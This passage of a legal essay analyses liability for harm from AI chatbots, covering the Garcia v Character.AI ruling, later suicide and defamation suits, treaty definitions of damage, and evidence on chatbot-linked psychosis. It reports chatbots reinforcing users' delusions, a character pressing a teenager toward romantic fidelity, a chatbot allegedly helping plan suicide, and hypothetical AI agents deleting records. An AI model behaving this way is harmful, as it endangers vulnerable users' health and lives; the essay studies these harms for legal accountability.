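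In her complaint, Garcia objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

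That reasoning favors claimants, because a resourceful lawyer can attribute almost any harmful message to the lack of a filter that the company could have installed.

Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that conduct outrageous enough for such a claim in Florida typically involves offensive physical contact, and Sewell had used the app through his phone and other devices. Her second reason was that the conduct was directed at him and his mother was not present. The lack of physical contact would defeat nearly any such claim by a chatbot user in Florida, even if the user was the direct target. Section 46 of the Restatement, which some of the California claimants rely on, does not require physical contact.

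### The free speech defence

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit. They relied mainly on the right of Character.AI's users to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom a state law stopped from buying beer.

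But at that stage Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves decisions about hateful posts to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. Conway did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and the defendants could have raised the point again once there was evidence.

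Judge Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). As a result, no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

A successful free-speech defence would not protect companies from every claim, because American law allows compensation for harm caused by some kinds of speech, including defamation and fraud. The defence would matter most where the complaint is really about an opinion or a story, and is much weaker against a complaint about a missing age check.

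### Critics and replies

The legal academic Eric Goldman criticized the order in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. He also calls the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. In his view, an app's design is part of its developer's expression. He faults Conway for not engaging with *Angelilli v Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. That court thought "addictive" was just another word for engaging.

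The free speech group FIRE made a related argument when it urged Conway to allow the early appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* compares AI to any other tool that people use to create expression.

Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, in effect offer a reply, although they do not set out to defend the order. They observe that courts now ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already regulates, such as a warning or a safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. A federal court in California took this approach to social media features in 2023. They also see a drawback for companies, which may win in the end but only after handing over internal documents about design and testing.

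Goldman's objection is weak for a missing report button, which a court can discuss without quoting any messages. It is strong for a character that stutters or claims to be human, because those design choices consist of words and a court can't easily discuss them without quoting them. He also argued that a missing age check can never be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That argument is now too broad, because the US Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages.

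Courts already draw similar lines without much trouble, as the Ninth Circuit did between the chart and the mushroom guide. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's patterns of response count as a product.

### Lawsuits since Garcia

In May 2026, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability. Calling the outputs dynamic could work against Google, because text that changes with each user is less like a printed page.

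In a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university, OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Garcia*, Conway found a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned.

According to the National Law Review, OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably be decisive in the coordinated California cases if the court accepts it. But negligence claims would continue, and the claimant in the social media case K.G.M. won in negligence. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically seen software as a service. The main authority given for this is a 1984 tax case about programs on punch cards, which offers little guidance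 on liability for injuries.

Claimants are combining product claims with other claims in case the product claims fail. In November 2026, a 13-year-old girl's lawyers sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped her plan suicide. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), her claims include defective design, missing warnings, negligence, fraud and emotional distress. She also relies on California's new law on companion chatbots, under which an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation without showing that the chatbot is a product.

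### A working test

An AI system's words look more like a product if the claimant could describe the defect without quoting the message that did the harm, and more like information if the same words would have done the same harm in a book. No court has adopted this test, but it sorts most of these disputes and fits the decisions so far.

| What the claimant complains about | EU directive of 2024 | *Garcia* |
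|---|---|---|
| No safeguards for users in crisis | Probably software | Product |
| Simulated human intimacy | Probably software if the company built it in | Product, but open to a free speech defence |
| A false fact | Depends on where the mistake arose | Probably expression, unless the claim is about design |
| A persuasive argument | Probably information | Expression |

**Missing crisis safeguards.** Suppose a user writes about suicide and the app carries on with a romantic story without mentioning a helpline. The claimant can describe the fault as a missing safeguard, and a book could never have responded to the user. If the company sold the app as crisis support, the claimant can also point to the directive, which requires judges to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so.

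**Simulated human intimacy.** One of the Character.AI characters asked Sewell to stay faithful to her and ignore other women. A novel could include that request, but a chatbot can direct it at one lonely user every evening for months. The product liability claim is strongest if the company trained its characters to behave this way. It is weaker if the user wrote the character, as Character.AI allowed, although Garcia alleged that the company's programming and training data still largely determined how such characters behaved.

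If a general chatbot lists a poisonous mushroom as edible, its answer is close to the book in *Winter*. An app built to identify mushrooms from photographs is closer to the compass if it makes the same mistake, because it has failed at the one task it was designed for. The user's liver is damaged in both cases. If the false fact is about a person, the natural claim is defamation. Robby Starbuck, who settled with Meta in 2025, is suing Google for defamation, and a judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

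Suppose a chatbot argues persuasively against antidepressants, and a user stops taking them and becomes seriously ill. The illness is damage, but a pamphlet could have contained the same argument, and for the claim to succeed a judge would have to decide that the argument was too convincing to be safe. The claimant would have a stronger case by showing that the company built the system to try one argument after another until the user gave in, because that is a complaint about how the software chooses its words.

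The user in the hospital case has a fairly good claim. A tendency to agree with whatever people say is a trait of the software, and an expert could demonstrate it with other conversations, without relying on any message the user received. The company would answer that each reply was an opinion, and that people are free to hold and hear mistaken opinions. But unlike a book, the software kept endorsing this user's delusion in reply to each new message for six weeks.

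## What treaties count as damage

An AI company can serve users in a hundred countries from one data centre, so the people it harms often live under different laws from its own. Governments faced a similar problem with aircraft, satellites, nuclear reactors and oil tankers, and agreed treaties that define which losses require compensation. They have no comparable treaty for AI, but anyone drafting one would probably borrow wording from the older treaties, and people have argued over some of that wording for decades.

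### Bodily injury in the air

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for accidents on international flights that caused a passenger's death, wounding or "any other bodily injury". The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced it between most countries, still refers to "bodily injury" in article 17. Passengers sue the airline themselves in a national court, and they don't have to prove that it was careless.

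In 1983 an Eastern Airlines jet flying from Miami to the Bahamas lost all three engines. The crew warned the passengers that they would have to ditch in the Atlantic, then restarted one engine and landed safely in Miami. A group of passengers sued for mental distress alone, and the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims in *Eastern Airlines, Inc. v. Floyd* (1991).

The only authentic text of the Warsaw Convention is in French, so the judges had to work out what *lésion corporelle* meant to lawyers in 1929. French courts already compensated some mental distress by then, but the judges found no French statute, ruling or textbook from the period that used this phrase for a psychological injury. The drafts also suggested a narrow meaning, since a 1925 version had made airlines liable for accidents in general and a committee of experts later introduced the narrower words. Nobody at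 the Warsaw conference seems to have discussed psychological injury, which many of the countries there did not compensate. The delegates mainly wanted to protect a young industry, and they capped compensation at about $8,300 per passenger.

The judges also looked at a treaty on rail travel, whose drafters had replaced "bodily" integrity with "physical or mental" integrity in the 1960s so that passengers could recover for purely psychological harm. Greece had proposed a similar change to the airline treaty in 1955, adding the word "mental" to article 17. No other delegation seconded it, but the judges thought this proved little.

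*Floyd* left open whether a passenger who suffers both physical and mental injuries can recover for the mental ones. The law firm Stewarts describes an Australian case, *Casey v Pel-Air*, in which a passenger had depression caused by her physical injuries and post-traumatic stress disorder caused by the accident itself. She recovered for the depression but not for the stress disorder. An American appeals court allowed wider recovery in 2017, in the case of a passenger who had pricked her finger on a needle in a seat pocket. Because the prick was a bodily injury, she could also claim for the mental anguish that the accident had caused her.

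A treaty can also take away claims that people would otherwise have. El Al's security staff searched Tsui Yuan Tseng before a flight from New York, and she suffered psychological harm but no bodily injury. In *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that she could not sue under New York tort law, because the Warsaw Convention excludes other claims for personal injury on international flights. This left her with no claim. An AI treaty that excluded other claims and defined damage narrowly would leave some people worse off than they are now.

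**The brain as part of the body.** In 2002 the House of Lords decided *Morris v KLM* and *King v Bristow Helicopters Ltd* together. In *Morris*, a girl under sixteen who was flying alone from Kuala Lumpur to Amsterdam woke to find the man in the next seat caressing her thigh, and she developed clinical depression. In *King*, a passenger developed post-traumatic stress disorder after his helicopter's engines failed above a North Sea platform, and the stress gave him a peptic ulcer. The Lords rejected the girl's claim and allowed the helicopter passenger to claim only for the ulcer.

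Lord Nicholls pointed out that the brain is part of the body, so an injury to it counts even if doctors in 1929 could not have detected it. He cited an American judge who wrote that "fright alone is not compensable, but brain injury from fright is". Litigation Letter's *What is bodily injury?* adds that doctors now have techniques for studying how the living brain works. But psychiatrists still diagnose depression and psychosis from symptoms, and a scan rarely proves either in a particular patient, so few claimants could pass this test.

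Lord Mackay had some sympathy for a wider reading, since "bodily" might only have been meant to distinguish injuries to the passenger from lost baggage and delays. He followed the American judges anyway, because he thought it crucial that the convention have the same meaning in every country.

The EU's Court of Justice broke with those judgments in *BT v Laudamotion GmbH* (2022). The left engine of an aircraft leaving London for Vienna exploded during take-off. As one passenger left by the emergency exit, the blast from the right engine threw her several metres. She had no physical injury, but doctors diagnosed her with post-traumatic stress disorder.

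The court held that airlines must compensate an illness like hers in the same way as a bodily injury, though it did not quite call it one. Otherwise, passengers with equally serious injuries from the same accident would be treated differently. Like the American judges, the court examined the drafting history. The delegates at Montreal in 1999 had recorded that they did not want to interfere with developing national case law on mental injury. The EU's judges thought this left the question open, whereas the American judges had treated the Warsaw delegates' silence as a reason to exclude psychological injury.

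The convention also aims for a fair balance between passengers and airlines, so the court set a threshold. GVZH's *The unparalleled series under the Montreal Convention* explains that the passenger must show harm that is grave or intense enough to affect their general state of health and that cannot be resolved without medical treatment.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive seems to draw on this test. Recital 21 repeats the phrase about the general state of health, but there it is enough that the harm *could* require therapy or treatment. If someone recovered at home from a three-week psychotic episode, an airline could object that the illness had passed without treatment, but a chatbot company could not. The directive is stricter on diagnosis because it requires a medically recognised condition. The airline test does not expressly require one, though in practice a passenger would need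 a medical report.

Clyde & Co's *Case insight* (2022) argues that the ruling contradicts decades of internationally recognised case law, and raises the possibility of a "tsunami" of claims. That worry seems exaggerated, because passengers can claim only after an accident and still receive nothing if they were only frightened. The loss of uniformity is more serious. British courts are not bound by EU rulings made after Brexit, so the passenger from the London flight might win in Vienna but lose in London under the same sentence of the treaty.

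If an AI treaty covered only "bodily injury", the outcome of the hospital case would depend on how the court read that term. An American judge would probably reject the user's claim for a psychotic episode. An English judge would ask for evidence of injury to the brain. A judge in the EU would probably accept the claim, since the user needed hospital care.

### Satellites, reactors and oil tankers

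Treaties on hazardous activities have longer definitions, and governments have usually extended them after an accident.

The 1972 convention on damage by space objects covers "loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health", as well as loss of or damage to property. Psychiatric illness would fit "impairment of health" fairly easily, but nobody has tested this, and governments have rarely used the convention. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up and scattered radioactive debris across a nearly empty part of northern Canada. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million. The convention's definition of damage does not mention clean-up costs, so Canada argued that contamination had damaged its property by making land unfit for use. The Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without accepting liability. Hugging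 Face could similarly argue that AI agents damaged its property when they broke into machines it then had to rebuild.

For nuclear accidents, the 1963 Vienna Convention listed death, personal injury and property damage, and left any other loss to national law. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 caused losses abroad that fitted this list badly. Farmers in western Europe had crops they could not sell, for example. They couldn't have used the convention anyway, because the Soviet Union had not joined it. When governments amended the convention in 1997, they added several economic losses:

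- financial loss that follows from injury or property damage
- the cost of restoring a damaged environment
- income lost by people who depend on that environment, such as fishermen
- the cost of preventive measures
- "any other economic loss" that the general liability law of the court's country allows

National law determines how far each of these applies. A French court could therefore award more than an English one for the same accident, because English law rarely compensates pure economic loss.

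The 1992 convention on oil pollution from tankers defines pollution damage as "loss or damage caused outside the ship by contamination", plus the cost of preventive measures. For harm to the environment itself, it allows only lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration. This limit goes back to a 1979 tanker spill in the Baltic, after which the Soviet Union calculated its loss with a formula based on the volume of polluted seawater. In 1980, the members of the international fund that tops up compensation for spills resolved not to accept an "abstract quantification" of damage. A court asked to award a fixed sum for each person a chatbot had manipulated would hear the same objection, although the Israeli judges in the silicone milk case did something quite similar.

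The oil fund pays for pure economic loss. Fishermen whose boats and nets stayed clean can claim for the catch they lost, and hotels can claim for cancelled bookings, if the link between the contamination and the loss is close enough. The fund looks at how near the business was to the spill, how far it depended on the affected coast, whether it had other customers or supplies, and whether it formed part of the local economy. After the tanker *Braer* ran aground in Shetland in 1993, Scottish judges rejected a claim by Landcatch, a company that raised young salmon in Argyll for Shetland's fish farms. The company had lost sales because of the spill, but the judges found its business too remote from the contamination.

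This approach is a useful alternative to the rule in *Spartan Steel*, under which the factory owner recovered nothing for the batches it could not melt. Judges can compensate some pure economic loss without letting everyone claim, provided they have workable criteria for closeness. But the losses in these treaties all come from a physical event at a known place. The user in the savings case was misled by an answer, so a drafter would need different criteria, such as whether the company knew what the user meant to do with it.

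A drafter who copied these definitions for AI would get very different results.

| Definition | Mental illness without physical injury | Pure economic loss | Deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention, article 17 (US courts) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Article 17 (English courts) | Only with evidence of injury to the brain | Not covered | Not covered |
| Article 17 (EU courts) | Covered if it needs treatment | Not covered | Not covered |
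| Space convention, 1972 | Probably covered | Not listed | Only if data are property |
| Nuclear convention, 1997 | Covered if the national court treats it as personal injury | Covered if national law allows it | Depends on national law |
| Oil pollution convention, 1992 | Depends on the national court | Covered if the link is close enough | Probably covered as "loss or damage" |

### Claims between states

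A state that breaks international law owes reparation to the state it has wronged. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as binding custom. Article 31 requires reparation for the whole injury, which includes "any damage, whether material or moral".

Material damage means harm to property or other interests that can be valued in money. Moral damage includes pain, the loss of loved ones, and the affront of an intrusion into someone's home or private life. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered the Democratic Republic of the Congo to pay Guinea $85,000 for the non-material harm that Ahmadou Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had suffered through unlawful detention and expulsion. The court found that such harm could be obvious even without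 specific evidence. The GDPR is stricter, because claimants have to prove the distress they felt.

States can suffer moral damage as well, and the usual remedy is an apology or a formal acknowledgement of the breach. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, the UN Secretary-General ruled that France should apologise to New Zealand and pay it $7 million.

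The definition can be this wide because a claimant state first has to prove that the other state broke an obligation, and this usually decides the dispute. In English negligence law, by contrast, the requirement of damage is one of the main limits on claims.

Governments can also agree on a list of what counts as damage in a particular conflict. The Register of Damage for Ukraine records claims against Russia over its invasion. People can now register the loss of access to healthcare and education, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). These losses would not count as damage in most tort claims.

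If a government ran thousands of AI-generated accounts to persuade voters in a neighbouring country to reject a trade agreement, the neighbour could easily show damage. It could claim the cost of an investigation or a repeat vote, and an apology for the affront. A repeat vote is a realistic expense. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence documents described a coordinated online campaign for one candidate.

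The neighbour would struggle to show a breach. International law forbids states from using coercion to intervene in matters that another state is free to decide for itself. Even dishonest persuasion is not normally coercion. Lies about when or where to vote come closer, because they can stop people from voting. Voters who had only changed their minds, like the user in the changed opinion case, would need their government to claim for them, and no government appears to have brought such a claim.

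Suppose the foreign government's AI agents delete the neighbour's pension records. Officials restore them from backups for 4 million euros, and late payments cost another million in interest. All 5 million euros would be material damage because the expense has a financial value. This would be true whether or not the records were property, a question that determines much of the freelancer's claim.

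Governments disagree about whether such an operation is unlawful in peacetime. France considers that a cyberattack with effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty. The UK doubts that sovereignty forbids anything beyond coercive intervention. The NotPetya malware wiped computers around the world in 2017 and caused losses in the billions. Several governments blamed Russia, but none appears to have claimed compensation.

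If a private company's agents deleted the records, the company's home state would be responsible for the deletion only if it had instructed or controlled the company. The state might still be responsible for failing to stop the deletion, because states must not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state.

### Harm without a physical cause

The International Law Commission also completed articles in 2001 on lawful but dangerous activities, such as running a chemical plant near a border. They require states to prevent significant harm abroad, but only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission set this limit to keep the subject manageable, and in particular to exclude the effects of one country's monetary or economic policy on another.

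This limit seems to rule out an influence campaign, a chatbot that reinforces delusions and nearly everything else that AI does through words. Deletion is harder to classify, and it is more sensible to judge it by what it leads to. If AI agents wiped the software that controls a power station and the lights went out, the consequences would be physical enough to meet the limit. The judges who upheld the hacker's conviction in *R v Whiteley* reasoned instead that he had rearranged magnetic particles on the disks. On that view, deleting the pension records was a physical process, but so is transmitting a telephone call, and the limit would exclude nothing.

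Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may not attack civilian objects, and before attacking a military target they must weigh the expected damage to civilian objects nearby. Burning an archive of paper pension records is plainly an attack on an object, but lawyers disagree about whether deleting the same records from a server is one.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data are not an object. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the word and on a 1987 Red Cross commentary that describes an object as something visible and tangible. They accepted that an operation can count as an attack if it stops a computer from working. Israel and Denmark have also taken the view that data are not objects.

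The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, arguing that civilians should not lose protection when paper files, such as medical, tax and social security records, are replaced with digital ones. France and Norway also treat civilian data as protected. The Red Cross has the better argument about purpose, because people left without a pension suffer equally whether the lost records were paper or digital. The narrower view is closer to what the drafters had in mind in 1977.

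The dispute affects compensation, because a state that breaks these rules in wartime may have to pay for the consequences. If the records are not an object and no computer stopped working, deleting them may not break any rule that protects civilian objects, and the victims may have no claim, no matter how large their loss is.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty refers to "adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not define damage.

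Article 14 requires governments to ensure "accessible and effective remedies for violations of human rights" that result from AI. This applies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations already require remedies, and it must be consistent with the country's own legal system. The article also lists some specific duties, which do not include compensation. Authorities and, where appropriate, the people affected must have access to information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. That information must be good enough for people to contest a decision, and they must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

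The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that governments should apply their existing legal frameworks, and mentions civil liability as one way to hold those responsible to account. It also ties the phrase "violations of human rights" to older treaties, including article 41 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under that article, the European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay compensation, including for distress. Someone harmed by a government's AI system therefore has an indirect route to compensation, but that route predates the AI convention.

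Two other articles come close to covering the changed opinion case, by requiring governments to seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely and to respect individual autonomy. According to the explanatory report, the drafters included autonomy partly because AI systems are capable of imitation and manipulation. But these articles put duties on governments and give the user no claim against the company behind the chatbot.

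The convention also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it might not apply to an intelligence service's influence campaign.

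The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention will take effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

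### Proposals for a liability treaty

No government appears to have put forward a draft treaty on liability for AI. The most relevant proposals come from academics.

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal academic, argued in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm done by their autonomous weapons even if no individual was to blame. She called such harm "war torts". In 2018 she extended the idea to "international cybertorts", meaning acts that use or undermine computer systems and cause significant harm across a border. A state would owe compensation even if the victim did not show that the act was unlawful. That would solve the main difficulty in the pension records example, where the damage is clear but it is unclear whether there was a breach. But governments that carry out cyber operations have little reason to agree to it.

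Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that AI developers should be liable in the way nuclear operators are. A developer would have to carry insurance and pay for a catastrophe up to a limit, even if no one proved it was at fault. Trout's proposal concerns national law, but the nuclear treaties show how governments could extend it across borders. The proposal would do little for the people in the four invented cases, because their losses are far too small to be catastrophes.

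A treaty to protect ordinary users would have to cover illness, financial loss and loss of data, and drafters already have models for each. They could take the phrase "physical or mental" from the rail convention, the test of how closely a loss is linked to its cause from the oil fund, and the destruction of data from the EU's product liability directive. Governments that wanted to protect a young industry, as they did with aviation in 1929, could instead choose "bodily injury" and a low limit on liability. If they also excluded all other claims, as the Warsaw Convention did in Tseng's case, the user in the hospital case could lose a claim that German or Canadian law allows today.

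## Proving the cause and putting a figure on it

A user whose psychotic episode counts as damage still has to prove that the chatbot caused it. In the hospital case, the company will say that people had psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed, and that this user was already deluded when the conversations began. Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause this kind of illness in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in the claimant. A drug might cause heart failure in some patients, but a claimant who has smoked for forty years could have developed it without the drug.

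### From a risk to a probability

Researchers often study general causation by comparing how common an illness is among people exposed to something and people who were not. The first rate divided by the second is the relative risk, or RR. Suppose that in one year 100 in every 100,000 people who don't use chatbots have a psychotic episode, and that 150 in every 100,000 heavy users do. (These figures are invented.) The RR is 1.5. About 100 of the 150 heavy users would have become ill anyway, so the product accounts for the other 50. If a court knows nothing else about one of the 150, the chance that the chatbot caused the illness is 50 in 150. The general formula is:

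probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| RR | Calculation | Probability that the product caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | 67% |

English and American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. By this formula a claimant needs a relative risk (RR) above 2, because at exactly 2 the chances are even. Some American courts have used 2 as a rough threshold, including the Texas Supreme Court in *Merrell Dow v Havner* (1997), a case about a morning sickness drug and birth defects.

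The formula assumes that the product explains the whole difference between the groups. If people who are already becoming ill talk to chatbots more, the RR will be too high. The formula also assumes that the product only adds cases, but the chatbot might make some users ill a year earlier than they would otherwise have been. They lose a year of health, yet a ten-year study would count them as ill with or without the chatbot, so the RR would understate the harm.

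Finally, the formula treats the claimant as an average member of the group. Chatbots might have no effect on most people but a large effect on people with a family history of bipolar disorder. The overall RR could then be 1.2, which gives a probability of 17%, while the RR for someone with that history could be 5, which gives 80%.

Judges are therefore wary of deciding cases on statistics alone. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a woman had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Exposure at the factory where she worked had raised her risk by 18%, which the formula converts to a 15% probability that the exposure caused her cancer. Her daughter won in the UK Supreme Court because English law has a special rule for mesothelioma, which requires only that the employer materially increased the risk. That rule would not help someone with psychosis. Several of the judges also doubted that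 group statistics alone could prove what had happened to one person.

In California, an expert may be allowed to testify that something causes harm even if no study has reached that conclusion. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl relied on *Garner v BNSF* (2024) when deciding whether to exclude eleven experts who would testify that social media can harm young users. *Garner* concerned a railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The trial judge in that case had excluded the experts because no study had concluded that exhaust causes that cancer. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that population studies show only associations and that experts have to judge whether an association is causal. It added that the first victims of a new danger should not lose their day in court because researchers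 have not finished their work.

Kuhl contrasted this with a 2023 case about a diabetes drug, in which the court excluded the evidence of the claimants' expert. He had relied on one trial, admitted that its result on heart failure could have been due to chance, and left out other human studies that had found no link. He had also misapplied the Bradford Hill factors, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, such as its strength, its consistency across studies, and whether more exposure brings more illness.

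### What the research on chatbots can prove

No study appears to have measured the relative risk of psychosis among chatbot users. The closest to a direct test of general causation is a 2025 trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine ways, combining three formats (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). People who used it more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

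That result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would normally provide. The researchers assigned the format and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. The assigned format and type of conversation had small, mixed effects. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and the trial measured loneliness and dependence, not illness. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, whereas Allan Brooks, the recruiter suing OpenAI, says he averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks. The ideal trial will probably never be run, because no ethics committee would let researchers encourage delusions for weeks to see who became psychotic.

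Surveys cover more people but cannot easily separate cause from effect. In January 2026 a team led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis published a survey of nearly 21,000 American adults. The odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms were about 30% higher among daily users of generative AI. Even if AI caused the entire difference, the formula would give a probability of causation of no more than 23%. AI may have caused none of the difference, because depressed people may turn to chatbots for company.

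OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. This is not evidence that ChatGPT caused the signs, because the estimate doesn't show how many of these people would have had them without it.

Health records bring the evidence closer to diagnosed illness. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 patients in one region for mentions of chatbots, and in 2026 they reported finding 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem. The count includes only patients whose clinicians had asked about chatbots and recorded the answer, so 38 is probably too low. But the study didn't compare chatbot users with similar patients who didn't use them, so it can't be used to calculate a relative risk.

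Case reports give more detail about individuals. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors could establish the order of events from her chat logs, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. In 2026 Stanford researchers analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. Because they chose only people who reported harm, their work shows what these conversations look like but not how often they end badly.

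| Evidence | Can a chatbot cause the illness? | Did it cause this claimant's illness? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The best design, but the 2025 trial did not measure illness | Only through the formula |
| Survey | Suggestive, but the illness may come first | Only through the formula |
| Health records | Suggestive; an RR would need a comparison group | A patient's own notes are good evidence |
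| Case reports and chat logs | Show a plausible way for it to happen | Good evidence of timing, weak on other causes |

Claimants therefore have reasonable evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but very little about how much chatbots raise the risk of becoming ill. This doesn't defeat the claim in the hospital case, because the user complains that an existing delusion got worse. An expert could assess causation from the transcript, the user's earlier medical history, and whether the symptoms eased when the conversations stopped.

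### Vulnerable users, suicide and shared causes

Courts in many countries say that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them. The Supreme Court of Canada explained the limits of this rule in *Athey v Leonati* (1996). A defendant pays for the whole injury if the victim had a "thin skull", meaning they were easy to injure but would otherwise have been fine, but only for the extra harm if the victim had a "crumbling skull", meaning they were going to get worse anyway. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), about stress at work, where it said that damages should reflect the chance that a vulnerable worker would have become ill anyway.

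The company in the hospital case would argue that this was a "crumbling skull" case, meaning that the user's condition was already getting worse. Much would depend on how the user was living before the first conversation. Someone who had an odd belief but slept well and went to work every day looks more like a "thin skull" claimant.

Suicide raises a different problem, because the victim's own act comes between the defendant's conduct and the death. American courts traditionally treated that act as breaking the chain of causation. They make exceptions if the defendant caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse, or had a duty to prevent the suicide. English law has moved further from the traditional rule. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man became depressed after a machine injured him at work, and killed himself nearly six years later. The House of Lords held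 his employer liable for the death because the depression resulted from the accident.

An earlier case, *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), concerned a prisoner who killed himself while the police knew he was a suicide risk. They had a duty to guard against this, so they could not use his suicide as a defence, but the House of Lords halved the damages because he was of sound mind and partly responsible. The same reasoning would suit a claim against a company that promised to direct users in crisis to help and failed to. A company that had made no such promise would have a better argument that a user's death was too remote from its conduct.

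Illness often has several causes at once, such as a divorce, cannabis use and conversations with a chatbot. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker inhaled harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. Since that case, an English claimant can sometimes succeed by proving that the defendant's wrong made a material contribution to the illness. California's test is whether the wrong was a "substantial factor", which must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause.

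### Articles 9 and 10

The European Parliament and Council accepted in the 2024 product liability directive that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people those products injure. The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make the defect and the link easier to prove.

Under article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. In the hospital case, this could include internal tests of how often the chatbot endorsed delusions, and complaints from other users. The manufacturer may have to create a document by compiling data it holds (recital 42). Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. They can also order the manufacturer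 to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Courts can order claimants to disclose evidence too, so the company could ask for the user's medical records and conversations with other chatbots.

Article 10 requires judges to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. The safety rules include legal requirements to keep logs.

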